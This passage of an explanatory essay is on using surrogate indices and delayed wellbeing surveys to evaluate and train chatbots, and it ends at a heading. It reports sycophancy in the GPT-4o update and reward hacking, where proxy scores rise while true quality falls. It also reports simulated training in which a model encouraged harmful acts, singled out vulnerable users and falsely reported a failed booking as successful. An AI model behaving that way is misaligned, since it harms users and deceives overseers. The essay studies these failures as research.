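This prediction is the surrogate index. In a new experiment, users of version B score 0.6 points higher on the WHO-5 in week two than users of version A, and spend 0.2 more days with friends. The company calculates the index for every user and averages it by arm. The arms differ by 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2, or 0.5 points, which is the estimated effect in month six. In symbols, with X for facts recorded before the experiment, such as age:

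index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X] in the first dataset

estimated effect = average index in arm B − average index in arm A

The index can be more precise than the outcome because it leaves out whatever happens to people after week two. If the index explains a share R² of the variance in month-six scores, and its assumptions hold, an experiment that uses it needs only R² times as many users as one that uses the scores themselves. With a correlation of 0.7 between index and outcome, that is about half as many users.

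This precision can be misleading. An index that explained only 10% of the variance in the real outcome would give a confidence interval about a third as wide as the outcome itself would, even though it would probably miss more of the effect than a stronger index. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such intervals leave out any error from false assumptions.

### Three assumptions

The arms have to be comparable at the start, given the recorded facts. If S(A) and S(B) are the early measurements a user would have with each version, then in the experiment:

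W ⊥ (S(A), S(B), Y(A), Y(B)) | X

Random assignment guarantees this. This condition would fail if the developer let users choose a version, because people who pick the one advertised as a good listener may be lonelier than other users.

The next assumption, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition with the recorded facts added:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

The early measurements have to capture every way the chatbot affects later wellbeing. Suppose users of version B slowly stop confiding in their friends. Their mood and social contact might look normal in week two, but they could be lonelier by month six.

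Surrogacy can also fail when something else affects both the early measurements and the outcome, even if the measurements capture every route by which conversations affect the outcome. A new job can improve someone's mood in week two and their wellbeing in month six. If the company doesn't know who got a new job, its equation will give week-two mood too much weight, and the index will treat a mood lift from a pleasant chatbot as if it would last like one from a new job.

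The third assumption, comparability, is that the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. With P for the dataset a person belongs to:

P ⊥ Y | S, X

This would fail if the first dataset came from students and the experiment included retired people, for whom a day with friends may matter more or less than it does for students. Recording age in X could solve that particular problem.

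When two versions have small effects, a missing route can easily reverse the sign of the result, because the error is roughly the whole effect that travels by that route, according to Athey and colleagues' formulas. A failure of comparability tends to distort the size of the result instead. If each extra point of week-two mood predicts a later score 0.5 points higher in the first dataset but only 0.4 points higher in the experiment, the part of the forecast based on mood will be a quarter too large.

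The company can't check any of this in advance. Athey and colleagues prove that without later outcomes from the experiment, the data can't contradict the three assumptions together.

### Forecasts compared with long trials

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Quarterly records for the next nine years showed that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over that period. To see whether they could have predicted this effect, the researchers hid the later Riverside data and fitted the index to data on 13,725 people from three other places.

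| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Forecast from the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's effect faded, so assuming that the average effect so far would continue would have greatly overestimated the long-term effect. After six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the real effect, seven and a half years before the final result. But with only one quarter of data, it predicted about a sixth of the real effect.

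The researchers had the real outcomes, so they could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, the treatment no longer clearly predicted the outcome among people with the same early measurements. The comparability assumption failed its test, though the datasets differed by only about one percentage point. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters would have been consistent with any effect from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain.

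GAIN was a favourable case because the surrogates included early measurements of the outcome itself. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the index on nine long trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The average true effect was 0.105 SD, and the forecasts were too low by about 0.05 SD on average. Indexes that predicted individual outcomes well were not noticeably less biased than those that predicted them poorly, so a good fit in the first dataset is little evidence that an index's effect forecasts are unbiased.

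An error of 0.05 SD is as large as the difference a developer should expect between two versions, although forecast errors were smaller when the true effect was small. If the index understated every version's effect by the same proportion, it would still rank them correctly. The ranking would be unreliable if one version affected wellbeing mainly through something nobody had measured.

Bernard and colleagues think missing routes explain much of the underestimation. Noisy questionnaires would also cause underestimation. Suppose the whole effect passes through week-two mood, but 19% of the variance in the questionnaire is error, as the Danish WHO-5 data suggest. The error weakens the relation between early and later scores in the first dataset, so the index underestimates the long-term benefit of each point of early improvement by 19%.

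Forecasts can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that people in historical data often receive further help later. If the company offered extra features to users who were doing well in week two, the index would attribute the benefits of those features to the week-two scores and overestimate the benefit of a new version.

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to handle these problems. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* combines many imprecise early measurements. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* corrects for hidden common causes by using other measurements as proxies for them. For example, answers about money worries might serve as a rough sign of a lost job. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, by Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, calculates the range of long-term effects that would be possible if surrogacy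 were false.

### The surrogate paradox

Underestimating a benefit is usually less serious than mistaking a harm for a benefit. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves people's surrogate scores, and people with better scores have better outcomes, yet the treatment worsens their outcomes.

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. CAST enrolled patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%, even though they had suppressed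 the irregular beats, which were the surrogate for the risk of death.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* adds that the usual tests of a surrogate's validity can't fully rule out the paradox. A harmful side effect can cause the paradox, but it can also arise without one. Suppose everyone benefits from talking to someone they know, and a new chatbot version prompts 30% of users to contact an acquaintance, which raises their WHO-5 scores by one point. Another 20% start confiding in the chatbot instead of a close friend, and their scores fall by four points. The share of users who talk to someone they know rises by ten percentage points, but the average score falls by 0.5 points (0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.5).

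Because of hidden differences between users, a change to a commercial product could increase short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes.

### How often early results mislead online platforms

Online platforms run so many experiments that they can check how often early results lead to the wrong decision. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, looked back at 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 arms in total. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each user's average daily result over 63 days, then compared the decisions a team would have made from the forecast with those it would have made from the real 63-day effect.

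Decisions based on the forecast matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the versions with forecasts good enough to launch, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. But the forecast identified only 65% of the versions that had a significant benefit.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the three figures together imply that only about one version in ten was worth launching. A team that never launched anything would have been right about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes it easier to predict. Still, faster decisions may justify missing a third of the good versions. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week experiments to find the same number of improvements, and shorter experiments could allow it to run up to four times as many.

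The index can also be a better objective than raw early results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), forecasts made after the first month matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

Most of the experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. Microsoft, for example, couldn't find a single experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions tend to involve pricing, games that charge players aggressively, and the quality of content:

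- Facebook started sending people only the notifications that were relevant to them. Time on the platform fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.
- Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group. These users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

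Making a chatbot flatter people less is probably more like these cases than like a typical Netflix experiment, so reversals could be more common among the changes a developer would make to improve wellbeing.

The experts also found that it was often hard to find a better surrogate than the early value of the outcome. When they built an index, they preferred to learn it from past experiments. The Pandora data showed that differences between users are a poor substitute for experiments. But learning an index only from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few platforms have run that many.

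An index may also stop predicting long-term outcomes when the company tries a new kind of change. Suppose visits on day 7 have always predicted visits on day 60. A team could raise day-7 visits by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Training a model to raise a surrogate would carry the same risk. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a company can run only a few.

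### Daily forecasts at Spotify

A surrogate index is usually calculated on a fixed date, such as day 14. Spotify has a method that uses partial results as they arrive. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) call these results "progressive feedback" in *Impatient Bandits*. The company wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to for 60 days, but a new podcast has no 60-day record.

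The system records whether each listener played the podcast on each of the 60 days after discovering it. Data on older podcasts show how listening in the first days relates to listening later. A statistical filter uses this relation and each new day of data to update the forecast for a new podcast and the uncertainty around it.

Suppose people played older podcasts on an average of 3 days out of 60, with an SD of 1 between podcasts. In the first ten days the average was 1.5 and the SD was 0.25, and the two figures had a correlation of 0.8. If people play a new podcast on an average of 2 of the first ten days, its 60-day forecast becomes:

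3 + 0.8 × (1 / 0.25) × (2 − 1.5) = 4.6 days

The SD of the uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.6, and it keeps falling as more days arrive.

In historical data, the forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. Whether people returned the day after discovering a podcast was a poor predictor by itself. Prior knowledge from older podcasts was essential, because in simulations without it, using partial results was about as bad as waiting for complete ones.

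Spotify then ran a two-month live test on a shelf of suggested podcasts. The control group's recommendations used only complete 60-day records, and the other group's also used the filter. For recently released podcasts, the filter increased listening per displayed recommendation by more than 50% over the next 60 days. Across the whole shelf, the days on which people listened rose by 7% and minutes of listening by over 10%. Recommendations led people to try a podcast slightly less often, so a company measuring only first plays would have preferred the old system.

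### Whether the same methods would work for wellbeing

Spotify and Netflix had an advantage because their early measurements were part of the final result. For example, an hour of listening in week one counts towards the 60-day total. A good mood in week two is not part of a WHO-5 score in month six, and whether the improvement lasts until then depends on how the chatbot produced it.

A simple index would predict the later effect by multiplying the early effect by the correlation between people's early and later scores. Three trials described earlier measured the same outcome twice, so they offer a rough test of this index. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7.

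| Trial and outcome | Early effect | Forecast | Later effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| overit, breakup distress, day 7 and about day 36 | 0.51 SD | 0.36 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Therabot, depression, week four and week eight | 3.50 points | 2.45 points | 3.71 points |
| Two weeks without AI, loneliness, at the end and two weeks later | 0.10 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.16 SD |

The forecast is too high for overit and too low for the other two, although the last result is imprecise enough to be compatible with its forecast. The correlation reflects how quickly people's scores change for many reasons, and a chatbot's effect may fade at a different rate.

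A different early measurement could make the forecast much worse. For example, an index based on first-session ratings in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would probably have favoured emotional conversations, the topic that turned out slightly worse for emotional health.

Chatbot users also keep using their assigned version after the early survey. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, a permanent change continues to affect people after the early measurements, which violates the surrogacy assumption. If a version gradually makes people more dependent on it, most of the harm could come after week two.

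To learn which early measurements predict later wellbeing, a developer would need to run many long experiments that measure wellbeing. The published trials are too few to substitute for these, and their products, outcomes and outcome windows differ too much for pooling to make sense. Twenty experiments with 3,200 users per arm would require 128,000 people to answer surveys at the start, in week two and in month six. At $25 a person, the amount Meta paid for two surveys, this would cost $3.2 million. Even then, if early and later effects correlated at 0.6 across the twenty experiments, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about 0.2 to 0.8.

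Even this correlation could be misleading, because the same people answer both surveys. An arm that happens to contain happier people will tend to score higher in both week two and month six, so early and later differences would be correlated even if no version had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues suggest splitting each experiment's users at random and comparing the early results from one half with the later results from the other.

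Checking an existing index takes fewer experiments than learning a new one. A company could use week-two results to drop versions that are clearly worse, keep the remaining ones running for six months, and compare each forecast with the six-month result.

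## Training a model against a predictor of wellbeing

A developer can use a surrogate index to compare finished versions of a model, and could also use it as the reward in training. Each conversation would get a predicted score soon after it ended, so the developer could train on millions of conversations without waiting six months. However, the predictor was fitted to conversations that the old policy produced. Training can reinforce any reply that raises the prediction, including replies the old policy rarely gave, and early measurements may not relate to later wellbeing in the same way for those replies.

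### A mood score with two parts

Suppose a user's mood after a chat is the sum of progress on the problem and a feeling of validation. Each unit of progress adds 0.5 to later wellbeing. Each unit of validation subtracts 0.1, perhaps because people who feel entirely in the right don't try to make up. In the old data, the two parts are uncorrelated and each has an SD of one unit. The developer records only the total, so the line that best predicts later wellbeing from mood has a slope of:

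(0.5 × 1² − 0.1 × 1²) / (1² + 1²) = 0.2

This predictor does a decent job of ranking past versions. If those versions differed about equally in progress and validation, the one with the better mood score would also have the better later wellbeing about 69% of the time. A new model can change the two parts separately, though:

| Change in the model's effect | Predicted change in later wellbeing | Actual change |
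| --- | --- | --- |
| One more unit of each | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| One more unit of progress | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| One more unit of validation | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Training will probably increase validation more than progress, because the chatbot has more control over it. Ruth's progress with her sister depends mostly on the two of them, but whether she feels validated depends largely on how the chatbot words its reply. Suppose the choice of reply accounts for 1% of the variance in progress and 25% of the variance in validation. Training would then initially raise validation about 25 times as fast as progress. Since five units of validation do enough harm to cancel the benefit of one unit of progress, the chatbot would do more harm than good from the start, while its predicted score rose.

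The notification example from Sigerson and colleagues works the same way. Suppose that in past experiments, people returned because they liked the product, and each one-point rise in the percentage of users returning on day 7 came with a 0.6-point rise on day 60. Sending a notification every seven days raises the day-7 percentage by five points, so the predictor forecasts a three-point rise on day 60. But the last notification before day 60 goes out on day 56, and the notifications don't make anyone like the product more, so the actual rise could be zero. A chatbot trained on a week-two survey might similarly learn to send a cheerful message on day 13.

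### The GPT-4o update

Thumbs-up clicks are a surrogate too. OpenAI added them to the rewards for a GPT-4o update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and the other changes included better use of memory, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. It still resembles the two-part example, because the clicks are informative about ordinary replies, where a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement.

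OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. They included no test for sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which overlapped with what training had rewarded. The users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI says it will now let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to try models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than clicks, but it is still a surrogate for wellbeing, since people can be satisfied with a chatbot that has made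 them lonelier.

### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced much worse behaviour in simulations, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had other language models play users who rated its replies. They trained the model on these ratings over several rounds, with new conversations in each.

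In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer could easily miss this harm in a wellbeing experiment, because a fall of half an SD among 2% of users lowers the overall average by only 0.01 SD.

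Mixing in safety training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, however, the model trained with this filter stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues ran their experiments without real users and chose settings where they expected trouble. The GPT-4o update suggests that feedback from real people can push a model in the same general direction, though it doesn't show that a model would target vulnerable users. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that excessive optimisation causes problems across training methods and model sizes, so the particular algorithm probably didn't cause the problems in the 2024 experiments. Errors in a reward cause harm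 when they favour particular behaviours, but a reward that is too high by the same amount for every reply still ranks the replies correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Researchers need to know the true reward to measure how far training can go before it does harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, to predict which responses it scored higher, then optimised a chatbot against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

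They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same replies. The formulas use its square root, d. When the chatbot writes n replies and the proxy picks the best, the gain in gold reward is:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula is:

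gain = d(α − β log d)

In this case, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance. Chai's system picked the best of four replies, which gives a KL divergence of only log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64, compared with about 10 for the best of 60,000. It therefore optimized fairly weakly against its reward model.

If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would improve the true reward by less than the proxy predicted but would never lower it, so such noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible replies. Reward and quality correlate in the old data because the old policy gives the worst reply only 2% of the time, but that reply has the highest reward, so training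 makes it common.

These experiments treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so they leave out any gap between what people choose and what is good for them. That gap may be the largest source of error in a wellbeing predictor.

### Refitting the predictor

One defence is to collect new outcomes after training, refit the predictor and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. Pooling the data from all rounds and restarting training from the original policy each time worked best. When training continued from a policy that was already over-optimised, the policy often failed to recover.

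Their gold model could label new replies immediately. If each round had to wait eight weeks for outcomes, four rounds would take at least 32 weeks, and with a six-month wait they would take two years. Real users would be using the faulty versions during that time.

New data may also do little to correct the predictor. Suppose the trained model gives every user one extra unit of validation. Mood and later wellbeing are related among its users as they were before, so refitting the predictor on those users alone still gives a slope of 0.2. Refitting it on equal numbers of old and new users lowers the slope only to 0.17. The mistake is obvious only from the averages, which show that mood has risen by one unit while later wellbeing has fallen by 0.1. To detect that fall reliably, the developer needs randomised arms and enough users.

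### Staying close to the old policy

A developer can also penalise the model for moving away from the old policy, where the predictor was reliable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a minimum for the true gain when the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the old policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in SDs, and χ² is another measure of distance between policies. In the two-part example, r is 0.55. If both parts follow bell curves, adding a unit of validation raises the proxy by 0.71 SD, but the distance term is 1.09. The formula therefore guarantees only that later wellbeing won't fall by more than 0.69 SD.

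Delay weakens this guarantee because early measurements correlate less with outcomes that occur later. At any given distance, the largest gain the formula can guarantee is about one-sixth as large when the correlation r is 0.1 as when it is 0.55.

It also matters whether the developer limits changes in the model's individual decisions or in the situations those decisions lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a system that gives insulin to people with diabetes and rewarded it partly for saving money. Slightly lower doses differed little from the old policy at each decision but led to very different blood glucose levels over time. Limiting changes in individual doses brought no improvement over the old policy. Limiting changes in both the doses and the situations patients ended up in cut the penalty for poor health by about a third. Similarly, a chatbot could be slightly more agreeable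 in each of 300 replies and leave Ruth in a very different state by week eight, but the developer can't observe that state during training.

Even a very small KL divergence from the reference model may not be safe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment with legal questions in which accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% to 33% between two early checkpoints while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence at the later checkpoint was only about 0.007.

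How far training can usefully move a model depends on how much the predictor has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model. By its formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by roughly 40%. This helps a developer with few wellbeing outcomes only if the comparisons are informative. In the noisy version of the paper's experiments, about a third of the labels were wrong. Suppose instead that 300 equally important replies together had an effect of 0.05 SD on week-eight scores. If a developer judged one of those replies by comparing two users' scores, the comparison would be wrong 49.995% of the time.

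### Using several surrogates

If the developer in the two-part example measured progress and validation separately, a fitted equation would recover their true effects of 0.5 and −0.1. Training would then reward progress and penalise validation. This works only if the model can't raise the progress score without users making progress, for example by persuading them that they have.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies another approach, combining several reward models, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, averaging reward models from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one when the models were small. Averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better with larger models. But if every predictor uses mood after the chat, combining them won't separate progress from validation.

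Delay makes the surrogates harder to choose, because learning the effect of each one takes long experiments and some harms may have no early sign.

### Keeping a long-term outcome out of training

The most reliable check is to measure wellbeing at the end of a long randomised experiment and never use that result as a reward. This doesn't require the developer to guess in advance how the predictor will fail. OpenAI's A/B test couldn't provide this check because it was short and relied on signals close to those used in training.

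Past experiments are a poor substitute because a model trained hard against a predictor may well fall outside the range they cover. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so the companies' long experiments include few changes with effects of that size.

A new experiment takes as long as the outcome window, while a training run might take days. By the time the result arrives, the developer may have trained several more models against the same faulty predictor. The developer can limit the harm by first giving the new model to a few thousand volunteers while everyone else keeps the old one, but an experiment of that size would probably miss serious harm to 2% of users.

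## Choosing between model versions or training individual replies

A developer with thousands of delayed survey answers could use them to choose which of a few finished models to release (version selection) or to raise or lower the probability of individual replies (per-response training). Version selection needs far fewer users and is harder to get badly wrong, but it draws very little information from each answer.

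### The gain from picking the best of four

Suppose a developer has four candidate versions whose true effects on wellbeing vary with an SD of 0.03. The developer randomly assigns n users to each version, then releases the one with the highest average score. The best of four draws from a bell curve lies 1.03 SDs above the mean on average, but the measured scores also contain chance error, so the developer will sometimes pick the wrong version. With τ for the SD of the true effects, the expected gain over picking a version at random is:

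gain = 1.03 × τ² / √(τ² + 1/n)

Here 1/n is the variance of the chance error in each arm's average.

| SD of true effects | 1,000 users per arm | 10,000 users per arm | Perfect measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.021 SD | 0.029 SD | 0.031 SD |
| 0.01 | 0.003 SD | 0.007 SD | 0.010 SD |

The top row is the best argument for selection, which doesn't require the developer to work out which replies mattered. Selection achieves about two-thirds of the available gain with 1,000 users per arm, and nearly all of it, or about 0.7 points on the WHO-5, with 10,000.

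Testing more candidates can help. If the developer spreads the same 40,000 users over 16 versions instead of four, the expected gain rises from 0.029 to 0.044 SD. With only 4,000 users in total, it rises only from 0.021 to 0.023 SD. But 16 finished models that differ this much would be expensive to build, and near-copies of one model more closely resemble the case in the bottom row.

A choice among four versions conveys at most two bits of information, equivalent to two yes-or-no answers. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* makes the same point about ordinary product tests, which supply about one bit per proposed update, and concludes that they have probably not shaped models much so far. Selection this weak is unlikely to produce a model that exploits flaws in the questionnaire. By comparison, Chai's system picked the best of four drafts for every reply, which adds up to as many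 as 600 bits over 300 replies.

This protection covers only the final choice. If training has already made all four candidates too agreeable, the developer will release a model that is too agreeable whichever one it chooses.

Choosing between model versions also reveals little about why one did better. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) says that so much changes between generations that it's hard to isolate the effect of any one training change. Testing the changes separately doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them, but one GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though each of its main changes had looked beneficial alone.

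### The case for training on outcomes

A developer choosing between model versions can only select behaviours that somebody has already built into one of them. Perhaps the most useful thing an assistant could do for Ruth is to ask, a week later, how the call with her sister went. If none of the four versions ever does that, more surveys won't help the developer discover it. Per-response training could discover it, because the system draws replies at random and would occasionally ask. If users who were asked did better, training would make the question more common.

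Training individual replies could also teach a model to adapt its style to each user. Suppose a warm style is 0.05 SD better than a cold one for half of users and 0.05 SD worse for the other half. The two versions have the same average, so choosing between them gains nothing. A model that always gave people their better style would gain 0.025 SD over either version. If it chose the better style only 60% of the time, the gain would shrink to 0.005 SD.

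The main objection is cost, since crediting a behaviour reply by reply took 3.8 million users in the earlier example, against 12,600 for randomising whole users. A convincing demonstration would therefore have to show that the method learned something from the outcomes. The developer could start with one model and make three new ones:

- one trained on users' real wellbeing outcomes;
- one trained identically, but with the outcomes shuffled among users, so that they carry no information about the replies;
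- one chosen by version selection, using the same number of survey answers.

The developer would then randomly assign new users to one of the three models in a long trial and survey them with a questionnaire not used in training. If the model trained on the real outcomes beat the shuffled model, that would show it had learned something from them. It would also need to beat the selected model to show that training on the surveys works better than using them to choose a version. Detecting an advantage of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 users per arm without a baseline survey. The developer should also repeat the training, because a single run can do well by chance.

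A cheaper first test would check whether per-response training makes a behaviour more common when a randomised trial has already shown that the behaviour helps. If it doesn't, the training is unlikely to find a better behaviour. Nobody appears to have published either test with outcomes measured weeks later.

### Uses between the two

A developer can learn more from selection by making versions that differ in one trait. Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness, and an instruction to the model could similarly vary how often it disagrees or suggests other people to talk to. If the effect is linear, testing only the two extremes takes half as many users as testing five evenly spaced settings. But if the best setting is in the middle, this test would miss it.

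The company can then use the result to revise its written rules for the model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 revision added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. The notes don't cite a wellbeing trial as a reason for the change, but a trial could justify such a rule or count against it.

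Such rules can affect individual replies without anyone dividing a survey score among them. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic built artificial scenarios from the ways people push back against Claude. For each scenario, Claude wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The grade is immediate, applies to one reply and isn't affected by other events in the user's life. If a wellbeing trial led to a change in one sentence of the constitution, this procedure could apply that change to every reply.

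This method is weakest where people turn the trial's result into a written rule, because they have to decide what the result means and the grader may apply their wording too broadly. For example, a rule against encouraging reliance could produce a chatbot that tells everyone to see a therapist. The revised model therefore needs its own trial.

Researchers can also use long-term outcomes to check surrogates, as in the study of 200 Netflix experiments. Sigerson and colleagues describe using the same kind of check to choose between decision rules, without assuming anything about why a rule works.

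Finally, the developer could choose a new version on other grounds and use wellbeing outcomes only as a veto, rejecting the version if users' wellbeing was significantly lower than with the current one. With 10,000 users per arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have a 97% chance of detecting a 0.05 SD drop in wellbeing. With 1,000 per arm, the chance would be only 30%, so a small trial could easily give false reassurance.

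Companies already use vetoes based on faster signals. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring detected more content flags. A veto based on a three-month outcome would come much later, so it would amount to a recall unless the company delayed the release.

### MultiScale policy learning

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) proposes a more systematic compromise. The method trains a family of policies on fast, plentiful feedback and uses slow, scarce feedback only to choose which policy each user gets.

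The developer can create the family in two ways. One is to train a single policy on fast feedback and then adjust it, for example by making its wording more or less varied. The other is to change what the fast feedback rewards. Suppose two reward models score each reply, one for comfort and one for candour:

reward = w × comfort + (1 − w) × candour

In practice, the developer trains one model whose behavior depends on the value of w in its instructions. Values of 0.2 and 0.8 then give two policies without a separate training run for each.

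Next, the developer assigns the two values at random and waits for the wellbeing outcomes. A rule for choosing w from what is known about a user has this estimated value:

average of (probability that the rule picks the user's w / probability that the experiment picked it) × outcome

This is inverse-probability weighting again. If the rule always picks the same value for a given user, the estimate counts only users who happened to get the value the rule would have picked for them. The developer keeps the rule with the highest estimate and never has to use slow feedback to judge an individual reply.

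The theoretical argument relies on a bound on how far a policy's estimated value can be from its true value. The bound is proportional to:

√((KL + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of slow outcomes, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and KL measures how far the best policies are from the range of policies considered likely at the start. If fast feedback has already brought the model close to the best policy, KL is small and fewer slow outcomes are needed. In a numerical example with 50 settings to learn, fast feedback determined 49 and left one for the slow outcomes. This reduced the number of slow outcomes needed by 98%, or by 88% after accounting for the fast feedback used.

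The saving disappears if fast feedback leads the model away from the best policy. It comes from having less to learn, not from less noise. Picking w for one group of users takes as many survey answers as picking between two model versions, and picking it separately for two such groups takes twice as many. The method is probably best understood as choosing a model version separately for each kind of user.

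Rastogi and colleagues tested it on conversations between language models. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat with rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness, weighted 80:20 or 20:80. Another copy of Llama 2 played one of two users, a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate answers. The simulated user rated each of the conversation's five turns as fast feedback, and the larger Llama-3-70b judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation.

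The method learned which weighting suited each user and achieved the highest overall satisfaction, while each fixed weighting was best for only one of the two. Choosing replies by their single-turn ratings did worse over the whole conversation, because some harmful replies seemed acceptable on their own but made the conversation worse later.

This shows that the procedure can work when slow feedback disagrees with fast feedback. It is weak evidence about months of real life, because the slow feedback came after only five turns, from a model that had been told what kind of person the user was. Ruth's survey score would be far noisier, and the developer would have no label showing which weighting suits her. The other two main experiments also used simulated long-term rewards. In a small test problem, a standard method that learned from the delayed result alone needed 10 to 62 times as many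 examples.

Rastogi and colleagues say that public data with feedback on several timescales is scarce, and that they have begun working with companies on real applications. They also list the method's focus on one-off choices as a limitation. The method doesn't model how today's setting changes the person who returns next month, an effect that matters a lot for wellbeing.

### An 18-week trial and the release calendar

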